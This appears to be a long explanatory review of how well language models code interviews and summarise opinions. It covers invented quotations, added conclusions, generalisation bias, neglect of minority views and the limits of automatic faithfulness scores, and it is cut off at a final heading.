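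A made-up example shows why this kind of error is worse than a random one. Suppose 30% of night staff and 20% of day staff say in interviews that they feel unsafe at work. A model catches 80% of the people who say so and wrongly adds 10% of those who don't. If *p* is the true share, the model reports

0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

which gives 31% for night staff and 24% for day staff. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7, but the conclusion is still right. When the error rates are the same for both groups, the reported gap is always the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two rates, here 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. As long as the model catches real cases more often than it adds false ones, the gap can't change direction, apart from the chance variation that comes with a small sample.

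Now suppose night staff more often speak a dialect the model handles poorly, so it identifies only half of those who feel unsafe.

| | Night staff | Day staff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Same error rates for both groups | 31% | 24% | 7 points |
| Model misses half of night staff's reports | 22% | 24% | −2 points |

Day staff now appear to feel less safe, so the employer might put its extra security on the wrong shift. Interviewing more people would reduce random variation, but it wouldn't correct this error and would make the wrong answer look more certain.

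Ashwin and colleagues suggest that models do badly here because Rohingya families hardly appear in their training data. Translation could be another cause, since the models were given machine translations into English, and interviews held in Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali. Either way, an analyst who relied on ChatGPT's codes would have reached the same wrong conclusions about refugees.

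### Newer and larger models

The journal version of the Rohingya study, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), includes Llama 3 among the models it studies and reaches the same conclusion. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that using a larger model won't help, because Llama 3B produced fewer stereotypes than Llama 8B. But Llama 8B also wrote the most accurate summaries, and results from three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters don't establish what happens in models many times larger.

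Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, tested how well four models of up to 70 billion parameters identified the most prominent values in 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. Six experts each marked these values in every interview, using a list of 58. The researchers grouped the 58 values into ten broad types and took each person's top three by majority vote, though the experts often disagreed. The best model, Qwen3 30B, came close to matching the experts as well as one expert matched the rest, and did better than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. But all four models chose "security" far more often than the experts did. Combining the answers of three models by vote raised F1 scores by 8 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, though this can't remove a bias that all the models share.

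*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) supports that concern. Several models tended to err in the same direction for the same demographic groups, so switching models wouldn't necessarily help. However, demographics had a fairly weak influence, and how much people disagreed about an item predicted far better whether a model would match them. Some of the losses that look like bias against a group may arise because that group's accounts are harder for anyone to label.

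*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025), in a version revised in August 2026, includes GPT-5, the strongest model in any of these tests. The model coded whether politicians expressed solidarity with migrants, and on what grounds. GPT-5 agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with each other, and so did gpt-oss-120B, an open model that an organisation with confidential transcripts could run on its own servers. These results are much better than those from Bangladesh, but parliamentary speeches are more polished than interviews, and the researchers compared periods and types of argument, not groups of respondents.

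Even so, the remaining errors were systematic. The models' raw results overstated solidarity based on shared group membership, while human coders more often saw compassion. Kostikova and colleagues reduced this distortion with a statistical method that estimates a model's systematic errors from a sample of human-coded texts and adjusts the totals. The same method could correct a comparison between refugees and locals if people had coded enough interviews from both groups. It would help little with the 21 firearm survivors, because a large enough sample would include most of the interviews, and adjusting totals doesn't restore passages missing from individual accounts.

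## How often does a summary say what nobody said?

Omissions leave readers knowing too little. A summary can also mislead them by adding something. Suppose an interviewer asks a nurse whether the handover between shifts feels "rushed and unsafe", and she answers, "A bit rushed, on Mondays." A model could go beyond her answer in four ways:

| Fault | What the summary might contain |
|---|---|
| Invented or altered quotation | One nurse said, "Every handover is a rush." |
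| Real quotation that doesn't support the point | Nurses distrust their managers: "A bit rushed, on Mondays." |
| Words given to the wrong speaker | One nurse called the handover "rushed and unsafe". |
| Added conclusion | The hospital needs a new handover procedure. |

Researchers have measured all four, but in different units. Some count faulty quotations, some count unsupported claims, and some count whole summaries with at least one fault. Their percentages are comparable only when the unit is the same.

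### Invented and altered quotations

A language model writes out a quotation word by word, like the rest of its text, rather than copying and pasting it. The wording can therefore change, or remarks by two people can merge into a sentence that neither of them said.

*Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst published results. In September 2024 the researchers gave Microsoft Copilot five published sets of interviews and documents about health. They used a single prompt to request everything from the first codes to an 800-word report with quotations. They then searched the data for each quotation, whole and in fragments. Of Copilot's 58 quotations, 22 were exact, 3 had changed words and 33 matched nothing. One of the 33 described workforce immigration as "an existential issue, especially for Scotland".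 It may have combined several real statements, but the researchers couldn't identify them. In a November 2025 correction, they replaced the supplementary list of quotations but not the averages used to calculate these totals.

The human researchers who first analysed the same data weren't faultless either. Jowsey's team couldn't find 15 of the 127 quotations those researchers published, though some may come from 39 interviews that were never released.

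In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) blamed the test's design for Copilot's failure and redid one of the five analyses. Copilot had invented seven of its eight quotations from that dataset, which was about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder. De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and left the themes for a later step. GPT-4o produced 273 quotations, and all 21 in a sample came from the data, though it had shortened four. In one, it cut the middle of a practitioner's remark, joining "there's never any childcare" to "we need to be able to provide".

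A sample of 21 is so small that, even if 13% of the 273 quotations were invented, it would miss them all about one time in 20. De Paoli also used a different product more than a year later, so the procedure may not explain the whole improvement. But the result shows that a high rate of invention isn't inevitable, even with a model that was already old.

A small change to the set-up can greatly affect how often a model presents its own words as quotations. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, Parkington, Teferra and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract quotations from 20 interviews with healthcare workers. It returned 417, and the researchers found only eight in which it had tidied the speech, for example by removing filler words. They then ran the same model on the same interviews with Braun and Clarke's guide to thematic analysis as reference material.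 This time, 68 of its 251 "quotations" (27%) were interpretive summaries in the model's own words. Perhaps the guide's focus on interpretation encouraged this.

Extra training can also make a model quote more exactly. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026) describes how a small model, Breeze-7B, turned made-up parent-teacher interviews into education plans that quoted the parents. At first, only 25% of its quotations matched the interviews word for word. After the researchers trained it on 582 examples of the task, 81% did, so quotation marks in a model's report still don't guarantee exact wording.

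### One prompt, 129 runs

Most of these tests judged a single output, but a model can give a different answer each time. In 2025, a consultant who trains user researchers, the people who interview customers for companies, ran a series of workshops centred on repeating the same analysis. Participants gave a model the same prompt and interview transcripts, then checked the themes and quotations it returned. *What can we learn from running qualitative analysis 129 times* summarises the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that participants ran locally.

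All four models produced plausible themes, but each also invented quotations or attributed them to the wrong person. None consistently supplied relevant quotations. Participants concluded that checking an analysis properly was more work than doing it themselves.

The first workshop had 31 researchers and used GPT-4o. According to *What happens when you run the same AI qualitative research synthesis prompt*, the number of themes ranged from 5 to 18, with a median of 10.5. The themes matched human ones fairly well, but every participant found quotations that were wrong or made up. The second workshop used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Proud consultant moment* describes one run in which all the quotations came from the first quarter of the transcripts. Jowsey's team had noticed that Copilot took most of its material from the first two or three pages.

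The workshop summaries don't include the share of quotations that were faulty, and every participant could have found a faulty one even if most were accurate. If each run produced 30 quotations, which is a guess, and one in ten was faulty, 96% of runs would contain at least one faulty quotation. The workshops also used a single dataset and models that have since been replaced.

Newer models can be much more consistent when the task is narrower. For *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), researchers had models label 2,494 items and ran four of the models a second time. The second run matched the first exactly for 71.1% to 99.2% of items, depending on the model. The study's main models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Applying labels leaves less room for variation than writing themes, and a consistent model can still repeat the same mistake every time.

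### Real quotations that prove too little

A quotation can be exact and still not support everything in the sentence beside it. A model might write that patients disliked the long waits and the way staff spoke to them, and attach "I waited three hours". The quotation supports only the claim about waits, but a reader who sees that it is real may also accept the claim about staff.

Summaries by current models often include claims that nobody made. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 made-up clinical questions to answer from medical guidelines, with an exact quotation for every claim. Software checked the wording of each quotation, then a model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) assessed whether the quotation supported every point in the claim.

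Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Nearly all the other quotations supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Most of its claims therefore had a basis in the source, but Claude had quoted too little of it.

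Guidelines are easier to quote than interviews because they are meant to state each recommendation completely in one place. A person in an interview may make half a point, change the subject and return to it ten minutes later. The exact percentages for guidelines won't apply to interviews, but summaries of interviews could well contain unsupported statements more often.

### The interviewer's words

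In an interview transcript, the question often states a point more clearly than the answer. If an interviewer says "So you felt nobody was listening to you?" and the participant says "Yeah, pretty much", a model may quote the interviewer's words as the participant's. Splitting the transcript into pieces makes this error more likely, because a piece can start in the middle of a turn and leave out the speaker's name.

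Parkington and colleagues found that 11 of GPT-4o's 417 quotations (2.6%) contained only the interviewer's speech. With the guide to thematic analysis, 2 of 251 did. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) cites a comparison on healthcare focus groups that found a strict invention rate of 1.2%, and a total error rate of 12.4% when partial matches and miscoded facilitator speech were included.

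These errors are few but damaging. An interviewer's question often contains the idea the study was set up to test, so a report that quotes the question as an answer falsely confirms the researchers' hunch. Searching the transcript for the quotation won't reveal the error, because the words are there.

### Conclusions that nobody gave

In *From transcript to insights*, Steijn, van de Loo and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research institute TNO used OpenAI's o1 to summarise interviews about workplace safety and help prepare reports for a government regulator. Experienced interviewers had spoken to staff at two organisations in the geothermal sector in late 2024, covering 14 themes such as leadership and learning from incidents. The model first summarised each interview, listing under every theme what was going well and what could improve. It then merged the summaries into one report per organisation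 and noted which interviews each claim came from. The prompts for both steps included an instruction not to interpret.

Steijn's team held seven interviews at the first organisation, and the report on it contained 114 claims. The team checked the 34 claims under four of the themes and traced 32 of them to the transcripts. The other two (5.9%) were conclusions that no interviewee had stated. One, which the researchers considered reasonable, was that periodic reassessments could help improve both the technical condition of the site and the way responsibilities were organised.

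With only 34 claims checked, the true rate could be between about 1% and 20%. A second run on the same transcripts gave 112 claims, and about three-quarters of the claims in the two reports matched. Merging the interview summaries into one report also lost material. In another sample of four themes, the summaries covered 42 of 44 points from the interviewers' notes, but the merged report covered 27 of 42.

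Added conclusions are the hardest of the four faults to detect. A reader can search the data for a quotation and check who said it, but an added conclusion is usually in the model's own words, so showing that nobody said it means reading everything. Added conclusions also tend to be sensible, and people are less likely to ask where a sentence came from when they agree with it. A safety expert, for example, will agree that reassessments help improve a site.

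Listing the source interviews helps readers trace a claim, but the claim can still overstate the evidence. A sample claim from the TNO trial is labelled "Clear support from top management for safety" but cites three interviews, fewer than half of those at either organisation. The text under the label does include the words "in multiple interviews", but a busy regulator may read only the labels.

### Filling an empty heading

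A model filling in a template with 14 headings may write something under each one, even if nobody discussed it. In the TNO trial, o1 made claims in 16 out of 98 cases where the interviewers had no notes for that person on that theme. Some or all of these claims may be sound, since the interviewers didn't write everything down and people often raised one theme while discussing another.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, asked five models to summarise what several documents contained on a topic that none of the documents covered. They told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases, but GPT-4o still wrote a summary up to 44% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79%.

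The same study reports that up to 75% of the content in model summaries of conversations is "hallucinated". Belem's team counted a bullet point as hallucinated if it matched none of the points on a reference list for the requested topic, so a true statement about a neighbouring topic would count, as would a bland opening line. When the researchers read more than 700 bullet points themselves, they found that most errors were harmless in this way. In the news summaries, invention or contradiction accounted for between 0% and 9% of each model's errors, and distortions, such as turning one person's opinion into a general claim, accounted for 9% to 37%.

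They also noticed that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to end summaries with one or two "takeaways". Added conclusions can easily appear there, because a closing lesson has to go beyond the individual points. These models are now two years old. The 75% figure also doesn't measure how often summaries contained invented content.

### From "these patients" to "patients"

The largest study of added generalisations used scientific papers instead of interviews. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that make a finding broader:

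- The summary drops the number or the group, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
- The past tense becomes the present. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats, and the summary stated that it "does not" increase them.
- A description becomes advice. Researchers wrote that their results supported the Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart disease, and the summary said that doctors should consider it as a preferred approach.

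The table shows the share of summaries that broadened an abstract's narrow conclusion. Each figure comes from tests the researchers ran on 100 medical abstracts in March 2025.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
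| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Most models did worse when told to be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, but they didn't test this. They also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries medical experts wrote for a journal's readers. The experts broadened findings no more than the articles did, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

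All three changes can happen to interview findings. "Seven of the twelve nurses felt rushed on Mondays" can become "Nurses feel rushed on Mondays", and then "The hospital should review Monday staffing". The percentages don't carry over to interviews, though, because an abstract already contains a carefully worded conclusion that the model only has to keep. Interviews contain no such sentence, so the model has to determine how broadly a finding applies.

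A summary of interviews can avoid all three changes and still mislead. "Participants felt rushed" is in the past tense, names the group and gives no advice, so Peters and Chin-Yee would not count it as too broad. But it could be based on comments from all twelve nurses or from one person, as in some of GPT-4o's summaries of Ronaghi's interviews.

### Why a low error rate can spoil most reports

A rate of 5.9% per claim sounds much better than 48% per summary, but the two could describe equally faithful models. If a share *p* of claims is unsupported and a report makes *n* claims, the chance that it contains at least one unsupported claim is

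1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Unsupported claims | 10 claims in the report | 30 claims | 114 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 68% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 90% |
| 6% | 46% | 84% | over 99% |

The last column matches the length of the TNO report. Even if o1 had been right 99 times out of 100, two out of three reports of that length would contain something that no interviewee said. The formula assumes that errors occur independently. If errors cluster in a few reports, more reports will have none, but the average number per report stays the same.

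At the rate Steijn and colleagues measured, a report of 114 claims would contain about seven added conclusions. An interviewer who sat through the conversations might recognise some of them, but the regulator, who wasn't there, could not tell them from the other claims.

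## Do minority views survive?

A summary can contain no fabrications and still omit minority views. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. If a model draws only on the satisfied reviews, every sentence in its summary comes from a real review, but readers don't learn about the noise.

### Two standards that can conflict

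A summary can aim for fairness by giving each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, or by giving every view a fair chance of appearing. These two standards conflict when a view is rare. In a 300-word summary, a view held by 2% of respondents would get six words under the proportional standard, which is enough to name it but not to explain it. If every view gets a full sentence, a view held by 2% of respondents can look as common as one held by 60%.

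Stating numbers helps a summary include a minority view without exaggerating how common it is. The sentence "Twenty of the 1,000 respondents said they could not enter the building" takes up 4% of a 300-word summary, twice the share of respondents it describes, but it tells readers how many people had the problem.

The standards can also conflict over larger groups, if people on one side repeat the same few points and people on the other each make a different one. Suppose twelve patients comment on a clinic. Four praise the staff, four praise the short waits, and the other four each have a different complaint (parking, signs, the phone line and the lack of step-free access). Proportional space means two positive points for every negative one, so with only two compliments to report, the summary has room for one complaint. If it includes all four, it has twice as many negative points as positive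 ones.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, use a similar example to argue for the second kind of summary, because it avoids repetition and reflects what both sides said. Their measure, Equal Coverage, splits a summary into single points. Software then estimates how likely it is that each comment implies each point, and averages the results for each group of commenters. The score is

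EC = (1/*K*) Σ |*p* − *p*ₖ|

where *K* is the number of groups, *p* is the average for all comments and *p*ₖ is the average for group *k*. A score of 0 means that the summary covers every group equally well. For the clinic, counting a match as 1 and anything else as 0, the scores are:

| Points in the summary | Share that are positive | Average for positive comments | Average for negative comments | EC |
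|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compliments, one complaint | 67% | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| Two compliments, all four complaints | 33% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| The same without step-free access | 40% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.025 |

Equal Coverage can miss the loss of a view because it compares pre-labelled groups, not individual views. In the last row, the complaint about access is missing, but the score barely changes. A summary that matched nobody's comment would get 0, the best possible score.

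Li's team asked people to judge 25 Amazon review summaries for which the two standards gave different results. The judgments were closer to Equal Coverage for 17 summaries and closer to proportional representation for eight. The lead was modest, the test was small, and the judges agreed with one another only moderately.

### What older models did with reviews

A single summary may favour one side by chance, so Li and colleagues added Coverage Parity, which averages each group's advantage or disadvantage over many summaries. The differences cancel out if some summaries favour praise and others favour complaints, but not if nearly all favour complaints.

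The researchers applied both measures to 13 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, using reviews, tweets and news articles. On Equal Coverage, no model scored better than sentences picked at random from the source. Random sentences tend to score well on this measure because each one often matches only the text it came from, which keeps the differences between groups small.

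The Amazon results are more informative. When most reviews of a product were negative, all six models examined in detail under-represented the positive ones. When most were positive, five of the six under-represented the negative ones, but usually by less. For Claude 3 Haiku, a positive review among mostly negative ones was 6.5 percentage points less likely than the average review to support a given point in the summary, while a negative review among mostly positive ones was 2.9 points less likely.

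### An early warning from Polis

People who run online public consultations had already raised the problem. On the platform Polis, participants post short comments and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports, which protects small groups. If one group has 900 people and another has 100, a statement that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second support has 82% support overall, even though few people in the smaller group agree with it.

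Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, tried an early version of Claude on a 2018 Polis conversation in which about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed how to improve their area. The researchers came from Anthropic and the nonprofit that runs Polis. When Claude summarised the comments in batches, it wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", without making clear which side the group was on. A version that could process all the comments at once was clearer, writing that one group favoured treating addiction as a health issue and the other favoured harsher sentences for drug users.

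Small's team still warned that such summaries might miss part of the range of views, and that consensus statements written by a model could bring back majority rule. They suggested showing each group's summary to its members for correction. They also proposed having a model rate how well a summary represents each comment, so that an analyst could start with the most poorly represented comments. But a model may not be a neutral checker. When the researchers asked Claude to vote in the Bowling Green conversation, its votes were closer to those of the more socially progressive group.

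### DeliberationBank: 3,000 opinions and 18 models

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also scores summaries against each opinion, but on a much larger scale. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives. The other five asked people to take a side, for example on accepting refugees or the Trump administration's tariffs.

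The researchers had 18 models summarise samples of 10 to 300 opinions, three times each. A small scoring model, trained on ratings from the 4,500 people who had judged earlier summaries, compared each summary with every opinion in its sample. It gave scores from 0 to 1 for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policymaking. The table shows the averages of these four scores for half of the models.

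| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.622 |
| GPT-5 | 0.617 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.615 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.614 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.609 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.594 |
| Grok 4 | 0.594 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.571 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (lowest of the 18) | 0.550 |

The best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.072, even though the worst has just 0.6 billion parameters. Either a very small model can summarise short comments reasonably well, or the scoring model does not reliably distinguish good summaries from poor ones.

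Scores improved as the sample grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models can't make good use of larger inputs. But a summary of 300 opinions has to represent more people than a summary of 100, so keeping the average steady is also an achievement. The average is a poor measure of how well summaries represent people with unusual views, because their scores could fall while everyone else's stay the same.

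In a separate check with 500 and 1,000 comments, an opinion's position in the list made no consistent difference for GPT-5 Mini or Qwen3 30B. This is more reassuring than Cunningham's results for parliamentary debates, where several models underrepresented people who spoke in the middle of the debate.

### Two ways of being in a minority

For the minority test, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, tariffs and how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways.

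The first method counted people as the minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and compared them with those who said it didn't or weren't sure. All the models represented the minority less well, with a gap in representativeness of up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

The second method identified minority opinions by their unusual content. Software turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings had similar numbers. It then measured how isolated each opinion was compared with its 20 nearest neighbours. On tariffs, it did this separately for people who expected a positive, negative or neutral effect, and the most isolated tenth of each group counted as the minority. On AI, it first sorted the opinions into eight topics. The average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

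The researchers repeated the second test on all ten original questions, using 300 opinions per question. Each model's average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040. As a control, they split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes as the minority and the rest. The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size doesn't explain the result.

The two methods mostly placed different people in the minority. Fewer than 10% of the people in at least one minority group were in both. For tariffs, the published figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

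One person who felt in the minority on tariffs wrote that they were unsure of the effect and that more data was needed, which many others also said. Another who felt in the minority described talking to AI about post-traumatic stress and feeling alone. The software instead flagged someone who thought tariffs were restarting conversations about race and someone who used AI for help with brewing kombucha, neither of whom considered their view unusual.

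Neither method counts how many respondents held a view. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 people had supported the tariffs, all for the usual economic reasons. The software would have compared them only with one another and flagged few of them for unusual content. If they believed that most Americans agreed with them, they wouldn't have reported being in a minority either. DeliberationBank therefore shows that models represent people less well when they believe they are in a minority or write something unusual. It doesn't directly test what happens to a small group of people who share an argument, such as the three employees who reported access problems in the office example.

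The results also depend on the prompt, a request for "an overall summary of the comments" that didn't mention minority views. They show what happens with an ordinary request, and a model told to include uncommon points might do better.

### Is a gap of 0.04 large?

The gap for unusual opinions is about half the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores, and the largest gap on tariffs is slightly bigger than that difference. By this measure, being in a minority can matter as much as having a far weaker model write the summary. The comparison is rough because the overall scores average four qualities, while the minority gaps concern only representativeness.

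The human raters chose one of five answers, from "not represented" to "fully represented". When the researchers converted these ratings to scores between 0 and 1, each step became 0.125, so a gap of 0.04 is about a third of a step and 0.08 is about two-thirds. A full step separates "mostly represented" (only minor nuance missing) from "partially represented" (main idea present, but with gaps).

An average gap of a third of a step could mean that everyone with unusual opinions fared slightly worse, or that nine out of ten fared as well as everyone else and the tenth fell about three steps, from "mostly represented" to "not represented". An organisation would worry much more about the second case, but it can't tell from the average which one occurred.

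It is also uncertain whether the summaries caused the gap. The scoring model was trained on human ratings of summaries and opinions, and few of those opinions can have been highly unusual. It may therefore detect a common argument in a summary more easily than a rare one, and give the rare one a low score even when the summary includes it. The random split doesn't rule this out, because random groups contain the same mix of common and rare wording.

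This problem is most serious for the second definition, which selects opinions because their content is unusual. Self-reported minorities often wrote ordinary things, so the gap of up to 0.08 on tariffs is harder to explain this way. But they also tended to express themselves less confidently, and the scoring model might handle doubt badly too.

Two tests could help answer this question. Researchers could add a clear statement of an unusual opinion to a summary and check whether the score rises as much as it does when they add a common opinion. They could also directly compare the ratings given by people with unusual and common opinions, since the raters had written down their own opinions. If raters with unusual opinions felt less well represented, the scoring model could not be the cause.

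### Newer models still organise comments differently

The models in DeliberationBank date from 2025 or earlier. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer ones, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alongside Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. Each model sorted 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits, recording whether each writer supported the rule and naming their main argument in one or two words.

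All four models were good at identifying support and opposition, with average accuracy between 92.7% and 95.6% on 150 comments that people had also labelled. But they divided the arguments into very different numbers of themes. Over five versions of the prompt, GPT-5.4 produced an average of 237 themes, Gemini 232, Llama 162 and Mistral 137. Mistral was also the most accurate on support and opposition, so an organisation that chose its model by that test could end up with the one that merges the most arguments.

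Finding more themes isn't always better, since a model may list the same argument under two names. Najera and colleagues also gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories drawn up by human experts. This removed the deepest disagreements between models, but the researchers argue that it hid differences in interpretation instead of resolving them.

Models may also favour some kinds of argument over others. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments that models wrote about proposed US regulations with comments from the public. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of the public's, and 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. Writing a comment is a different task from summarising comments that already describe people's experiences, so this is only a hint about what a summary might leave out.

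### Prompts and designs that keep more views

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. *REFER* (2025) describes prompts that make a model work with frequencies, such as "eight out of ten reviews", before it writes. The method draws on research showing that people reason more accurately about frequencies than about abstract probabilities. According to Aghaebe and colleagues, it can help larger models cover minority opinions but is less reliable with smaller ones, which may have trouble extracting the frequencies.

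Aghaebe's team used a separate step to combine opinions before a model wrote the summary. In their tests on film reviews, one model recorded each critic's opinion of up to seven aspects of a film, such as the plot and the pacing. A formula then found the overall verdict that disagreed as little as possible with the individual critics, and a second model put that verdict into words. GPT-4.1 rated how well the summaries covered the critics' opinions on a scale from 1 to 10. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.45 when it combined the reviews itself and 6.89 with the new method. GPT-5 scored 7.03 without the method, so it mainly helps weaker models. The method also uses a fixed list of aspects, so the summary would leave out a critic's objection to anything else.

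Other designs change which answers the model sees. Some tools search a large collection for a few relevant answers and summarise only those. Thakur and colleagues at Amazon selected reviews to match the whole collection's mix of opinions, from strongly negative to strongly positive. On each of three collections, the best-suited version of their method reduced the mismatch by at least 43% compared with ordinary search. With five reviews per summary, a panel of five model judges preferred the summaries from one version in 51 of 156 comparisons and those from ordinary search in 8. The other 97 were ties.

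Thakur's team also compared this version with a method that picks reviews to be as varied as possible. Their version did 8 percentage points better when judges assessed whether the proportions were correct, but about the same when they assessed whether every perspective appeared. Matching proportions does little for very rare views, because a perfectly matched set of 20 reviews would include, on average, only 0.4 reviews expressing a view found in 2% of all the reviews.

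*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a method that classifies opinions and then draws some from each category. This stratified sampling can guarantee a minority view a place in the sample, but only if the view has its own category.

A more radical option is to give up on a single summary and show readers several positions side by side. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a program called PROSE, which builds a list of statements for different groups of like-minded people. It first looks for statements that a group strongly approves of, then gradually lowers the level of approval it requires so that it can represent the people who remain. Several statements in a list can make similar points, though, so readers may still have to work out which differences matter.

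## Can automatic scores detect an unfaithful summary?

The surest way to check a summary is to read everything it summarises, but organisations that rely on summaries usually lack the time. Researchers who compare hundreds of summaries have the same problem, so many use software to score them. For example, the DeliberationBank results on minority views are based on scores from a small model trained to imitate human raters.

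Older methods compare a summary with one that a person wrote. Newer methods check the summary against the source or use a language model to score it.

### Comparing a summary with a human one

*ROUGE* (2004) describes a set of measures that count the words and phrases a summary shares with an "ideal" human one. In the basic version,

ROUGE-*N* = matching runs of *N* words ÷ all runs of *N* words in the human summary

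Suppose the human summary is the faithful 27-word version of the 40 office comments. The language model's version ("Staff oppose the return. Commuting cost is the main reason. Management should subsidise travel.") contains six of the human summary's words, so ROUGE-1 is 6/27, or 0.22. If the model had written "Staff support the return" instead, the score would still be 0.22, because the human summary also contains "support". Counting pairs of words would lower the score only slightly, from 3/26 to 2/26.

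BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. It turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in that sentence, then pairs each word of the human summary with the most similar word in the machine's. Its coverage version is

Recall = (1/*m*) Σ max cos(*rᵢ*, *sⱼ*)

where *m* is the number of words in the human summary, *rᵢ* is one of those words, *sⱼ* is a word in the machine's summary, and cos is 1 for a perfect match. "Travel expenses" now gets credit for matching "commuting cost". But words that appear in similar sentences tend to have similar numbers, and people use "oppose" and "support" in very similar sentences. The same goes for "most" and "some", so a false proportion may cost a summary very little.

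Both methods also assume that the human summary is correct. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Human summaries of opinions are an even less reliable standard, since those of product reviews reflected common views only slightly better than random sentences did.

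### Does the source back up the sentence?

An entailment test uses a small trained model to estimate how likely it is that someone who read the source would conclude that a sentence in the summary is true. It doesn't need a human summary for comparison. Question-answering methods turn the summary into questions, answer them from the source, and check whether the answers match the summary.

Malon compared these methods with human decisions about whether a customer review mostly implied a sentence from a summary. He used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing scores 0.50. SummaC, the best entailment method, scored 0.80, compared with 0.65 for word overlap and 0.60 for question answering. The question-answering method recognised only 21.5% of the pairs that people had judged consistent. One of the generated questions, "What type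 of shoes run a bit narrow?", is about the shoes and presupposes the customer's opinion that they run narrow.

SummaC did best when it accepted any sentence with at least a 4% chance of following from the review. People evidently count a sentence as "mostly implied" even when it doesn't follow logically, so a checker with a normal threshold would reject many sentences that people consider fair.

Long sources create another problem, because many checkers can't read them whole. The usual solution is to search for the passages most similar to each summary sentence, test the sentence against each passage, and keep the best result:

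score(*s*) = max *M*(*s*, *dₖ*)

Here *s* is the sentence, *dₖ* is one of the passages and *M* is the checker. The summary's score is the average over its sentences. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tried this with six checkers on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o reworded the summaries in ways meant to keep them accurate, for example by swapping synonyms or using a logically equivalent negative. The scores from all six checkers changed to some degree, and negatives caused problems even for the steadier checkers.

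AlignScore's results also depended on the amount of surrounding text. The same court summaries averaged 0.36 when AlignScore was given only single sentences from the source, and 0.64 when it was also given the two sentences on either side. Mujahid and colleagues had no human ratings to show which score was closer to the truth, but customers would learn very little from either score if a company reported it without the settings.

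### No single comment implies "most"

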